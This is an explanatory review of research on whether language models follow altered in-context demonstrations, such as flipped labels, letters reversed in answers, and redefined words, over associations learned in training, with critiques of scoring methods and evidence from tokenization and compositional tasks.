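# Label-Reversal Experiments in Large Language Models: Can Examples in a Prompt Override Learned Associations?

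## In-context learning and the different ways to reverse a label

Label-reversal experiments test whether a large language model will follow examples in its prompt that differ from what it learned in training. Researchers write a short list of questions and answers, alter the answers, and add a new question for the model to answer. The model may follow the pattern in the altered answers, or it may give the ordinary answer, such as *cold* as the opposite of *hot*, Paris as the capital of France, or *chien* as the French word for *dog*. The term "reversal" covers tasks that require different things of the model, such as spelling *cold* backwards and replacing it with a wrong word.

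### Models, prompts and demonstrations

A language model processes text in units called tokens. A common word is often a single token, while a rare or misspelled one is split into several. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In the simplest procedure for generating text, which Xiao and Zhu (2025) describe in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, the model adds the most probable token to the text and repeats.

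The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them. Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next in a huge body of text more probable. If "Paris" often appears near "France" in that text, training creates a link between them in the weights. This link is a learned association, which papers often call a "semantic prior".

A prompt is the text a user gives the model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. Their prompts contained worked examples (demonstrations) followed by one unfinished item (the query). They typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fitted into GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. Several later papers call the number of demonstrations "context length", which can also mean length in tokens. A prompt with no demonstrations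 is "zero-shot". The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so any adaptation, called in-context learning, comes from the prompt alone.

Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from training. Altered demonstrations can sometimes show which is happening, whereas with ordinary ones the model gives the same answer in either case.

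### Three steps behind one answer

Take a prompt with two demonstrations and a query:

hot → cold
tall → short
big → ?

The model needs three steps to answer *small*. It must work out from the demonstrations that the task is to give the opposite (task inference). It must produce the opposite of *big* from its weights, because *small* does not appear in the prompt (recall). Then it must give the answer in the format the demonstrations show, here a single lower-case word.

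When a prompt lists pairs of antonyms and ends with *big*, a wrong answer can hint at which step failed. *Large* suggests that the model did not infer the task, *narrow* that it inferred the task but recalled the wrong antonym, and "The opposite of big is small" that only the format was wrong. The right answer, *small*, is less informative because the two words occur together so often that the model might produce it with hardly any task inference.

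Researchers can test whether a model has inferred the task separately from whether it gives the right answer. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) uses a prompt that pairs Germany with Berlin and then gives Japan, and examines whether the token *Berlin* triggers the token *capital*, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the correct answer. A model could pass this test and still fail to produce *Tokyo*.

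*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) makes a better-known distinction between "task recognition", which is identifying a familiar task and applying what the model learned about it in training, and "task learning", which is picking up a new mapping from the demonstrated pairs. Task recognition thus covers both inferring the task and recalling what was learned. Combining the two does little harm when the task is sorting film reviews, but a good deal when the model must recall a word and then do something further to it.

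### Five manipulations of the same prompt

The table shows each manipulation applied to the hot/cold prompt. Two rows need a two-class task, so in those rows the task is to sort adjectives by whether they name *more* or *less* of something. In the unaltered version, *hot* goes with *more* and *short* with *less*.

| Manipulation | Demonstrations | Answer for *big* | Does a rule carry over to an unseen query? | Is the learned association still needed? |
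|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter reversal | hot → dloc, tall → trohs | llams | Yes | Yes: *big*–*small*, before the spelling step |
| Changed relation | hot → boiling, tall → lofty | large | Yes | A different one, *big*–*large* |
| Swapped labels | hot → less, short → more | less | Yes | Yes for sorting the adjectives; the usual label contradicts the examples |
| Shuffled answers | hot → short, tall → slow, fast → cold | None | No | The examples give it no role |
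| Unrelated labels | hot → foo, short → bar | foo | Yes | Yes for sorting; *foo* and *bar* carry none |

**Letter reversal** keeps the correct answer but spells it backwards. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, give the example of "positive" becoming "evitisop". In the antonym version, the model must find the opposite of a word and then reverse its letters, so *big* becomes *llams*. This doesn't contradict the learned association between *big* and *small*, and a model without that association could produce *llams* only by luck. A failure is therefore poor evidence that training has overridden the prompt. The model may instead have trouble with the spelling, because it processes text as tokens and *small* may be a single token. Wang and colleagues also found that Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, gave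 the correct reversed word less often than it gave *gib*-type answers, which reverse the query itself and skip the antonym.

With a **changed relation**, the correct answer is a synonym instead of the antonym expected in the familiar prompt. The model learned both relations in training and has to infer from the demonstrations that the less obvious one applies, so this is mainly a test of task inference.

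**Swapped labels**, called "flipped labels" in most papers, exchange the answers of a classification task. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) labeled positive film reviews "negative" and negative ones "positive". To follow these examples, the model must use its stored knowledge to tell a good review from a bad one, then give the opposite label. Swapped labels therefore directly test for override, which means following the mapping shown in the prompt when it contradicts a learned association.

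The demonstrations must include both labels. *Hot* and *tall* both belong with *more*, so a swapped prompt built from those two words alone would show only the answer *less*. A model could simply repeat that answer, and its score could be mistaken for evidence of override. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and found that when all eight demonstrations carried the same label, accuracy on test items from the other class fell to 12% or lower in every model.

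**Shuffled answers** are the manipulation that readers most easily misjudge. Suppose a prompt pairs France with Tokyo, Japan with Cairo and Egypt with Paris, and then asks about Germany. No answer is right, because the demonstrations contain no rule that applies to Germany. A model that answers *Berlin* therefore has not failed to override anything. The one exception is a query that repeats a demonstrated country. The model can then find the earlier item and copy the answer that followed it, which is lookup (many papers say "retrieval") and requires no general rule.

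The counterpart in classification is to draw every label at random, as Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) did in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. Their analysis explains why a model can still perform well. Random labels break the pairing of inputs with answers but preserve the kind of text in the inputs, the set of possible labels and the layout of the prompt, which can be enough to identify a familiar task. Pan and colleagues formalise this idea by saying that, under pure task recognition, the model's prediction depends on the list of inputs and the list of labels but not on how they are paired. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) points out that an experimenter who randomises labels still expects the original answer, whereas one who swaps them expects the new one.

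**Unrelated labels** replace the answers with symbols that have no connection to the task, such as *foo* and *bar*. The labels' meanings neither help nor mislead the model. Wang and colleagues explain success here as a two-stage process in which the model infers which inputs count as alike, then finds a similar demonstration and copies its label. For example, *big* and *hot* both name the larger end of a scale, so if *hot* was labeled *foo*, the model answers *foo* for *big*. This works only if inputs share labels. If every word had its own symbol (hot → foo, tall → bar, big → ?), there would again be no rule.

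Symbols chosen to be meaningless may still favour one class over another. Pan and colleagues noticed that "0" tends to suggest "negative", so they drew a new assignment of symbols to classes for every prompt.

### How the experiments keep score

In a classification test, experimenters usually compare the probabilities the model gives to the permitted label words and take the most probable one as its answer. Others let the model write freely and match its first word to a label, which leaves some answers unusable. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, excludes these from the scores.

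The choice of answer key matters more. Wei and colleagues score against the original labels even when every demonstration carries a swapped one. In a two-class task with equally common classes, guessing scores 50%, and a model that classifies perfectly and flips every answer scores 0%. A falling score therefore indicates that the model is succeeding at the override, as Wei and Zhou (2023) explain in Google Research's post on the study. Few models classify perfectly, however. One that was right 80% of the time before the swap should score 20% if it flips every answer, because it also flips its mistakes. Swapping half the labels in a two-class task amounts to assigning them at random.

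Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, score against the replacement labels, so for them 100% is perfect override. With two classes, and every answer on one label or the other, the conversion is easy:

accuracy against altered labels = 100% − accuracy against original labels

With three classes instead of two, chance drops to about 33%, and an answer can match neither the original label nor the altered one. Krishna Kumar's results for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1 Instruct show the difference. On two-class film reviews with swapped demonstrations, 47.4% of answers matched the original label and 52.6% the altered one, for a total of 100%. On a three-class test of whether one sentence follows from another, the shares were 58.9% and 27.0%, so about 14% of answers matched neither.

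Word-pair tasks are even further from the two-class case. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so chance accuracy is practically zero, and a score of 0% against the original antonyms could mean perfect letter reversal or complete gibberish. Only a score against the altered answers can distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues score a reversed word token by token, so a string that starts correctly and then goes wrong can earn partial credit.

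Krishna Kumar measures separately whether an answer agrees with the true label, with the model's own zero-shot answer, and with the demonstrated mapping, which a single accuracy figure does not distinguish. The second comparison is useful because training may have left the model with a wrong belief, in which case the true label is a poor measure of the learned association. The paper's headline measure, the "semantic override rate", counts answers that match both the original label and the swapped label. No answer can match both, because swapping makes them different. The rate would be zero even for a model that followed the swapped labels every time, so the zero reported across eight models follows from the definition and is not evidence about override. Agreement with the demonstrated mapping is the relevant measure.

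Giving up the original answer doesn't prove that a model has learned the new mapping. Liu assigned five nonsense words as answers in eight demonstrations without following any rule, so there was no mapping to learn. Four models still put between 42% and 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on the sensible answer. The models had adopted the vocabulary of the demonstrations.

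Accuracy also stays the same when probabilities change but the top answer doesn't. Kossen and colleagues therefore report log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, which kept improving with more demonstrations after accuracy had levelled off. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, uses the difference between the log-probabilities of two answers. One prompt defines *doctor* as *forest* and asks for a word related to *doctor*. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 Instruct, the log-probability of *forest* was about 8.0 higher than that of *hospital*, the usual associate. When words with little meaning of their own replaced *doctor*, the difference averaged about 16.6. If *forest* and *hospital* are the only options, accuracy is the same in both cases, even though the old association cut the difference by about half.

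### Weighing examples against what training left behind

Probability theory has a standard rule for weighing new evidence against an earlier expectation, and much of the literature borrows it. Suppose two rules compete to explain a prompt: "give the opposite" and "give the opposite spelled backwards". Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds measure how much more plausible one rule was than the other before any demonstrations. For a language model, they reflect how often the training text followed each rule. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the demonstrated answers under one rule divided by their probability under the other. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which measure the rules' relative plausibility after the demonstrations. Each further demonstration that favours the same rule shifts the odds further towards it, so a strong expectation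 takes more examples to overturn. A rule with a prior probability of exactly zero stays at zero however many demonstrations favour it.

Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022 that in-context learning works this way, with the demonstrations serving as evidence about which of the concepts learned in training is at work. Wang and colleagues give a formula of this form for an idealised model trained on a mixture of linear-regression tasks. The weight on one training task relative to another equals their original ratio times a factor that depends on how closely the prompt's inputs resemble each task's usual inputs and how well each task predicts the demonstrated answers. One finding by Kossen and colleagues fits this account. Their models learned unrelated labels more slowly than the original ones and faster than swapped ones, as expected if the prior favours the original labels, disfavours the swapped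 ones and is neutral towards the unrelated ones.

Researchers disagree about whether trained language models do this kind of Bayesian inference. Wang and colleagues think the existing Bayesian theories have too little content to predict how real models handle unfamiliar tasks. Liu goes further and calls the nonsense-word result inconsistent with the Bayesian account, arguing that varied nonsense should count as uninformative, so the model should still give the sensible answer. That argument seems hasty, because eight nonsense answers in a row are rather good evidence that the next answer will also be a nonsense word, even though they don't show which word it will be.

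## Antonyms, capitals and translations with the answer spelled backwards

Language models have long had trouble with backwards words. When Brown and colleagues introduced GPT-3 in 2020, they tested whether it could turn a backwards word such as *stcejbo* into *objects*. GPT-3 solved fewer than 1% of these puzzles, even with demonstrations. It solved about two-thirds of the puzzles in which it had to remove stray punctuation and spaces from between a word's letters.

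Reading a backwards word is a different skill from writing one. GPT-3's puzzle tested reading. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) also tests reading, by giving the model a problem with the letters of every word reversed and an explanation of the change. The experiment that established letter reversal in research on in-context learning tests writing, and the model must find the answer before spelling it backwards.

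### The experiment on Llama-3-8B

Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B word pairs from four tasks: antonyms, countries and capitals, English to French, and English to German. They reversed the letters of every answer, so that *hot* went with *dloc* and *dog* with *neihc*. The pairs came from collections that Todd and colleagues used in 2024 to study function vectors, which are internal representations of a task. Wang and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations and, for each number, averaged the accuracy over 128 test items.

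The paper scores the output against separate answer keys for the reversed query and the reversed correct answer, and the reversed query scores higher (*gib* over *llams* for *big*). It presents the scores as curves, and its argument depends on which curve is higher, not on particular values.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the result reflects, "to some extent", the model's tendency towards tasks that appeared in its training. Both kinds of reversal are rare in ordinary text, they say, but reversing a word already given is less rare than working out an answer and then reversing it. This claim about frequency is a reasonable guess, since they give no count of how often either kind occurs in Llama-3's training text, which Meta has not released.

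### One prompt worked by hand

Here is a prompt of this kind, with three capitals as demonstrations:

France → siraP
Japan → oykoT
Egypt → oriaC
Germany → ?

The table compares the demonstrated answers with what three possible rules would produce.

| Query | Demonstrated answer | Reverse the query | Give the capital | Give the capital, then reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | siraP | ecnarF | Paris | siraP |
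| Japan | oykoT | napaJ | Tokyo | oykoT |
| Egypt | oriaC | tpygE | Cairo | oriaC |
| Germany | ? | ynamreG | Berlin | nilreB |

The rule "reverse the query" doesn't fit any of the demonstrations. This is a problem for the idea that the model simply prefers the more common task, because evidence should override such a preference.

An example with invented numbers shows how a few demonstrations can outweigh a strong initial preference for the wrong rule. Suppose that reversing the query is 1,000 times as common in training text as reversing the capital. Suppose also that demonstrations may contain mistakes, and that someone who meant to reverse *France* would write *siraP* 1% of the time. This is a very high estimate, since a mistake could produce any string. If someone following the correct rule, reversing the capital, would write *siraP* only half the time, each demonstration multiplies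 the odds in favour of that rule by 50. After two demonstrations the odds are 2,500 to 1,000, and after three they are 125 to 1.

The frequency explanation could still hold if the model gives the two-step rule almost no prior probability, because nothing like it occurred in training, or if the model doesn't weigh whole rules against each other. The theory that Wang and colleagues develop in the same paper doesn't help much here, because it favours tasks that predict the demonstrated answers, and reversing the query predicts none of them.

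*ynamreG* is still partly right, because it is a backwards word like all the demonstrated answers. A model that had picked up only this much from the prompt would need a word to reverse, and the closest one is the query, *Germany*. It would have inferred the form of the answer but missed the relation between country and capital. However, a model that had inferred the entire rule but failed to retrieve the letters of *Berlin* might also reverse *Germany* instead, so the output alone can't distinguish the two cases.

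### Controls that would separate the explanations

At least five explanations fit the result, and each suggests an experiment.

| Why the model might write *ynamreG* | Control | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It has not inferred the task | State the rule in words above the demonstrations | *nilreB* becomes more common |
| It cannot recall the capital | Use ordinary answers: France → Paris, Germany → ? | *Berlin* is often missing |
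| It cannot spell backwards | Supply the capital: Paris → siraP, Berlin → ? | *nilreB* is often missing |
| It cannot do both steps at once | Show the middle step: France → Paris → siraP, Germany → ? | *nilreB* becomes more common, although each step already works alone |
| It prefers the commoner task | Train models on text with known amounts of each task | The error follows the amounts |

Wang and colleagues report none of these controls for the letter-reversal test. The control with the middle step is also flawed, because writing *Paris* between *France* and *siraP* makes the rule much easier to infer. To avoid this, an experimenter would have to state the rule in both versions of the prompt and compare the results.

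The experiment accidentally includes a control. Whenever the model correctly writes *ynamreG*, it has spelled "Germany" backwards, so Llama-3-8B can reverse words to some extent, at least words that are in the prompt. The strength of this evidence depends on how the scoring works.

### What the accuracy figures count

Wang and colleagues give partial credit for single tokens, which makes their averages hard to interpret. If the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits *nilreB* into *nil*, *re* and *B*, an average of 33% could mean that a third of the words were entirely correct or that each word had only one correct token.

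Token scoring can also penalise a correct answer. A model can write *llams* as five single letters or as longer pieces such as *ll* and *ams*, but only one of these divisions matches the answer key. The paper does not make clear whether the model had to continue from its own earlier tokens or from the correct ones. Continuing from the correct ones is easier, because the start of a backwards word often reveals the rest.

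These problems affect both curves, but another lowers only the curve for the correct answer. *Big* has at least two good opposites, *small* and *little*, and many English words have several good translations. If the answer key contains *llams*, a model that writes *elttil* gets little or no credit, even though it has inferred the rule, recalled an antonym and spelled it backwards. The reversed query has only one possible form, so it doesn't lose points this way. Part of the gap in the antonym and translation tasks could therefore come from the answer key. The capitals task is a fairer comparison because most countries have a single capital.

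For some pairs, the same answer gets credit under both keys. For example, the reverse of *impossible* is *elbissopmi*, which begins with the reverse of *possible*, and the French for *table* is *table*. Such overlaps would narrow the gap between the curves, so they can't explain it.

Chance is a smaller worry. With 128 items and an accuracy of around 10%, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points if each item is scored as right or wrong. A gap of 2 or 3 points at one number of demonstrations would therefore mean little, but chance is much less likely to produce a gap in the same direction at many of them.

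So the ordering of the curves is probably real, but we can't tell from it how often the model wrote a complete backwards word of either kind. Experiments that test each skill separately are more informative about the cause.

### Letters inside tokens

Failed recall is the least plausible explanation. Capitals, common antonyms and everyday French words are among the first things researchers test on models of this size, and smaller models recall many of them. A failure to spell the answer backwards is more plausible because of how the model receives text.

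Each token enters the model as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole token and has no separate entries for its letters. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, show how irregularly a word can be split into tokens. GPT-4's tokenizer splits *strawberry* into *str*, *aw* and *berry*, but splits it differently after a space or in capitals. The variants they list use 22 distinct tokens, and a model has to learn from its training text that the variants all spell the same word.

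Reversal makes this worse, since the tokens of a backwards word have no simple relation to those of the original. If *small* is one token and *llams* is two or three, the model can't produce the answer by rearranging tokens. It has to retrieve the letters of *small* in order, and then find tokens that spell them backwards.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on letter-level tasks. When the models had to state the number of letters in a word without written reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for single-token English words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, so this drop reflects both token count and word length.

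In a cleaner comparison, they paired each English word with a string of random letters of the same length. Random strings break into smaller tokens, averaging 1.9 characters against 3.2 for English. Across all the tasks, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a significant difference between the two kinds of input, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. Models have never seen most of these strings, so familiarity can't be the reason. Larni and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller tokens, which hide fewer letters each. The 97.7% is slightly at odds with this explanation, since a single-token word hides all of its letters. Perhaps those words are so short and common that models have learned their lengths.

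In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested Llama-3-8B, the model used in the letter-reversal experiment, on 19,724 lower-case tokens of at least five letters from its vocabulary. After demonstrations such as *hello : h e l l o*, the model spelled 94.41% of them without a mistake, so it clearly has access to the letters of its tokens. Amber, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, scored only 58.86% on tokens from its own vocabulary, so this skill varies a lot between models of similar size.

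Hiraoka and Inui then looked for where the letters come from by training small classifiers to predict each letter from the numbers inside the model. The classifiers got the first letter right more than 80% of the time from Llama-3-8B's embeddings, but did progressively worse on later letters. They could predict the rest of the spelling reliably only from further on in the model's layers, the successive stages of calculation that turn the input into a prediction. In Llama-3-8B, their accuracy rose sharply a little under halfway through the layers.

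A score of 94% for forward spelling doesn't imply a similar score for backward spelling, for two reasons. A backwards word begins with the final letter, which is harder to get from the embedding than the first. A model that spells forwards can also use the letters it has already written. After *t o*, it needs only the *k* of *token*, but to write *nekot*, it has to produce the *n* before it has written any of the other letters.

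Rabe and colleagues provide a direct test of whether knowing a word's letters is enough to spell it backwards. They trained models with and without the spelling of each token built into its embedding. In their largest pair of models, with about 900 million parameters each, adding the spelling raised accuracy at counting a given letter in a word from 12.6% to 27.4%, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. On spelling a word backwards, both models scored 0%, writing *wheat*, for example, where the answer was *taehw*.

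The prompts for that test named the task, with three demonstrations of the form *cat reversed is tac*, and the models didn't have to recall an antonym or capital. They failed at the spelling step alone. These models are very small by current standards, and the reversal test had only 100 words, so we can't assume that Llama-3-8B would also score zero. Llama-3-8B's error was also different, since it did reverse the query at least in part.

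### Copying backwards when every letter is a token

Tokenization can't be the whole problem. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) put spaces between characters so that each letter or digit was its own token. They asked Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 32 billion) to copy strings of 10 to 50 characters either forwards or backwards. Copying backwards was harder for every model, at every length and with every wording of the prompt. It was also harder when the prompt contained only inputs and outputs, so words like "forward" and "reverse" were not responsible.

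They find no mathematical reason why the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models, should learn one direction more easily than the other. They attribute the difference to training. Ordinary text constantly repeats names and phrases, so a model gets a lot of practice at finding an earlier occurrence and continuing from it, but very little at moving back to what came before. Further training on these tasks removed the difference in the cases where the theory predicts that a model can extend the skill to longer strings.

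This is the best support for Wang and colleagues' appeal to training frequency, but it supports only the claim that a model is poor at reversing when it has had little practice. It doesn't follow that the model reverses the query instead of the answer because reversing the query is the more common task, as they claim.

The letter-reversal experiment would be easy to run with spaced answers (*hot → d l o c*). *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) uses the same spacing in a plain reversal task, *g r o w n → n w o r g*, to keep the tokenizer's effects out of a test of rule-following. Spacing might not remove word knowledge altogether. According to *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026), models that receive ordinary text one character at a time process it by rebuilding the words internally, rather than by reasoning about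 the characters directly. This hardly matters for the letter-reversal test, because the model needs the word *cold* anyway, and spacing would still let it write the answer one letter at a time.

### When both steps work and the combination fails

Research on composite tasks comes closest to providing the missing controls. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones, and tracked how nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters performed on them during training. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the target exactly. Several of the composite tasks closely resemble the letter-reversal experiment, such as *hello → ruojnob*, which requires translating the word into French and then reversing its letters.

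Accuracy on composite tasks that involved reversal usually stayed at zero throughout training. Liu and colleagues mention this only in a footnote explaining why they excluded tasks with almost no change in accuracy from another analysis. It is still some of the most useful evidence on the question, because the other composite tasks in the collection act as controls.

Given the French word *bonjour*, a model may have to write *hello*, *HELLO* or *olleh*. The ability to translate into English and write the result in capitals emerged during training in OLMo-2 7B, one of the nine models. Translating and reversing is among the tasks that usually stayed at zero. All three tasks need the same translation, so the difficulty must come from the reversal or from combining it with something else.

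The capitals task also counts against a simple preference for common tasks. Words in capitals are far more common in text than words translated and then put in capitals. A model that fell back on the more common operation would answer *BONJOUR*, but OLMo-2 7B learned to answer *HELLO*. This is a different model from Llama-3-8B, and the comparison is indirect, but an explanation based on frequency should account for why the error is expected in one case and not in the other.

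Other composites in the collection require no recall of facts or meanings. One converts *AFGHANISTAN* to lowercase and reverses it, giving *natsinahgfa*. If accuracy also stays at zero on tasks like this, the model's knowledge of antonyms or capital cities isn't the obstacle. Exact matching may help explain why Liu and colleagues found zeros where Wang and colleagues could plot two curves. A model that regularly gets one token of a backwards word right earns partial credit under token scoring but none under exact matching.

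Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, ask more generally whether a model that can do two steps separately can do them together. They tested each step and the combination on 18 composite tasks, with 10 demonstrations per prompt. Of the items on which a model gets every separate step right, the "compositionality gap" is the share on which it fails the combination. For Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task.

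One task removes the last letter of a word and reverses the rest, so that *responsible* becomes *lbisnopser*. It involves no knowledge beyond spelling. Out of 2,946 words, Llama 3 (3B) got all the separate steps and the combination right on fewer than 10. One of those steps was reversing the whole word, so the low number could mean that the model can't reverse words, can't combine the steps, or both.

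Another of their tasks replaces reversal with translation. The model sees an English word and has to give the Spanish for its opposite, as in *bogus → auténtico*, by way of *authentic*. The 3-billion-parameter model succeeded at this task often enough for Khandelwal and Pavlick to study what happened inside it. They converted the numbers at each layer into the words they most resembled. The English antonym appeared partway through the layers, before the Spanish answer. When they transplanted the internal state from one prompt into another, the output shifted towards the translated antonym of the transplanted word, which suggests that the model was using the intermediate result.

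So even a small Llama model can infer from demonstrations that it should find a word's opposite and then transform it, and it can hold the opposite internally without writing it down. The model translated some opposites correctly, even though translating the query directly would surely be more common in training text. This makes it less likely that Llama-3-8B failed to infer the two-step rule in the letter-reversal test. The demonstrations in that test are harder to read, though, because a string such as *dloc* may consist of unfamiliar fragments, and the model has to recognise *cold* in it before it can relate the word to *hot*.

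Reversal may be special because of the order in which the model carries out the steps. To produce the first token of *llams*, a model must find *small*, get its letters starting from the end, and choose a token that spells them, all in one pass through its layers. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's experiments, intermediate answers typically peaked around layer 18 of the 28 in Llama 3 (3B). Hiraoka and Inui found that the letters of tokens in the prompt became readable a little before the halfway point in Llama-3-8B. If an antonym appears only after the layers where most letter extraction happens, there may not be enough layers left to spell it backwards. The letters of *big* are available from the start, because *big* is in the prompt.

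This explanation is speculative because it combines measurements from two models, and nobody has traced the letter-reversal task itself in this way. But it explains why accuracy would be higher for the reversed query than for the reversed answer without assuming that one task is more common. Unlike the frequency account, it also predicts that the model should do much better if it can write *small* before *llams*.

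### Written steps and newer models

A model that is allowed to write out its work can split the task into easier steps. Given *big*, it can write *small*, space out the letters as *s m a l l*, reverse them to get *l l a m s*, and join them into *llams*. Each result is in the text before the model needs it for the next step. Spacing the letters also gives each one its own token.

Khandelwal and Pavlick compared models with and without written reasoning on four composite tasks, including the Spanish antonyms but not letter reversal. The gap was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for its reasoning model o4-mini. Between two DeepSeek models, the gap fell less, from 41% to 31%. The OpenAI models may differ in other ways, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the larger drop.

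The gap also shrank with model size, from 72% in the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% in the one with 405 billion, but it did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction to the prompt, such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap remained but shrank faster as models grew, and Llama 3 (70B) came much closer to eliminating it. At least in the larger models, some apparent failures to combine steps are therefore failures to infer the task. Failed task inference thus remains a possible explanation for the results of the letter-reversal experiment, even if it is not the leading one.

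Llama-3-8B dates from 2024, and Liu and colleagues tracked models of at most 13 billion parameters. Newer open models are much better with letters. In Larni and colleagues' tests, models of 27 billion parameters or more usually scored at least 90% on four of the simpler tasks. One of these was to decide whether a word is a palindrome, which requires a model to compare the letters from each end but not to write the word backwards.

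Developers can also train models directly on spelling backwards. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a library of more than 100 automatically checked exercises for training reasoning models, includes one on this skill. The words have 3 to 10 letters in the standard version and 5 to 20 in a harder one. A model with enough practice might succeed at *big → llams* because it has become better at spelling backwards, even if it is no better at inferring tasks from demonstrations. If a recent model passes a letter-reversal test, an experimenter would therefore want to know whether it had practised on exercises like these.

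Written reasoning doesn't always improve performance on letter-level tasks. On the same palindrome test, with four demonstrations in each case, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% without reasoning and 88.6% with it. An experiment on letter reversal in current models would need to report results with and without reasoning, along with scores for recall alone and reversal alone.

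## Words given new meanings and capitals swapped between countries

A model that fails a letter-reversal test may not have worked out what the demonstrations have in common. Experimenters can largely rule this out by stating the rule in words, such as "In this game, small means big", which leaves very little to infer. If the model still favors *tiny* as a synonym of *small*, the most likely cause is what it learned about *small* in training.

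The prompt has to make clear that the model should treat the false statement as a rule. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, told models, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital of Poland. A model that answers *Warsaw* may have failed to override its training, or it may have taken the statement for a mistake, which is what many users would want. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) used the same kind of prompt on 31 models. Replacing the bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the false capital in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points.

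An explicit redefinition avoids most of this ambiguity. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) included a task with prompts such as "Redefine π as 462", followed by a question about the first digit of π, with 4 and 3 as the possible answers. Every series of models scored above chance at its smallest size, but more than half scored at or below chance at their largest. This fits the idea that larger models have learned the usual meaning more strongly, which makes it harder for a prompt to override.

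The best current models no longer have this problem. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested models on 1,244 items from that task. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%. Without the redefinition, both GPT models gave the usual meaning on about 98%, so the redefinition changed their answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the new meaning on only 63.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to bring the problem back. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini mostly held steady or improved on McKenzie and colleagues' tasks as they reasoned for longer.

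Even so, a model can be right on almost every item while the old meaning still takes probability away from the new one.

### Doctor, forest and hospital

Han-yu Wang, who did not work on the letter-reversal experiment, set out to measure that loss. Wang adapted the design from the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word and slow down when the word names a different colour.

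Each item has a familiar word, a new answer that the definition supplies, and an old associate. In the prompt described earlier, which asks for a word related to *doctor*, these are *doctor*, *forest* and *hospital*. The score is the margin between the two answers:

margin = log P(*forest*) − log P(*hospital*)

A low margin could have causes that have nothing to do with doctors. *Hospital* might simply be a more common word than *forest*. Wang therefore runs the same prompt with a word of little meaning, such as *class*, in place of *doctor*, and keeps *forest* and *hospital* as the two answers. The measure of interference is

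interference = average margin with neutral words − margin with the familiar word

In Gemma-2-2B Instruct, defining *class* as *forest* gave a margin of 16.78, and the average over six neutral words was 16.64. Defining *doctor* as *forest* gave 8.03. The interference is therefore 16.64 − 8.03 = 8.61.

Converted from logarithms to odds, these figures show that the model gave *forest* about 17 million times the probability of *hospital* with a neutral word, and about 3,100 times with *doctor*. The old association reduced the odds by a factor of about 5,500, but the new meaning, *forest*, would still have a probability of 99.97% if those two words were the only options.

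So interference doesn't always change a model's answer. Whether it does depends on how large the margin would have been without it. Wang reports margins and not error rates, so we can't tell from the averages below how often a model would have given the old answer.

### Opposites interfere least

Wang tested 176 items, each in four wordings, on 11 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. Average interference was positive in all 11 models, ranging from 1.31 in Gemma-2-9B Instruct to 2.71 in Qwen2.5-7B. It also varied with the wording of the rule, averaging 3.15 when the prompt presented the new meaning as part of a game and 1.75 when the prompt presented it as a technical term.

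The items fall into four families. The last column shows how much interference rises with each extra unit of preference for the old associate.

| Redefinition | Example | Old associate | Average interference | Rise with association strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | *small* means *big* | *tiny* | 1.16 | 0.03 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Arbitrary | *doctor* means *forest* | *hospital* | 3.97 | 0.20 |
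| Another sense or entity | *jaguar* means *car* | *animal* | 2.66 | 0.15 |
| Technical term | *thread* means *process* | *sewing* | 2.54 | 0.19 |

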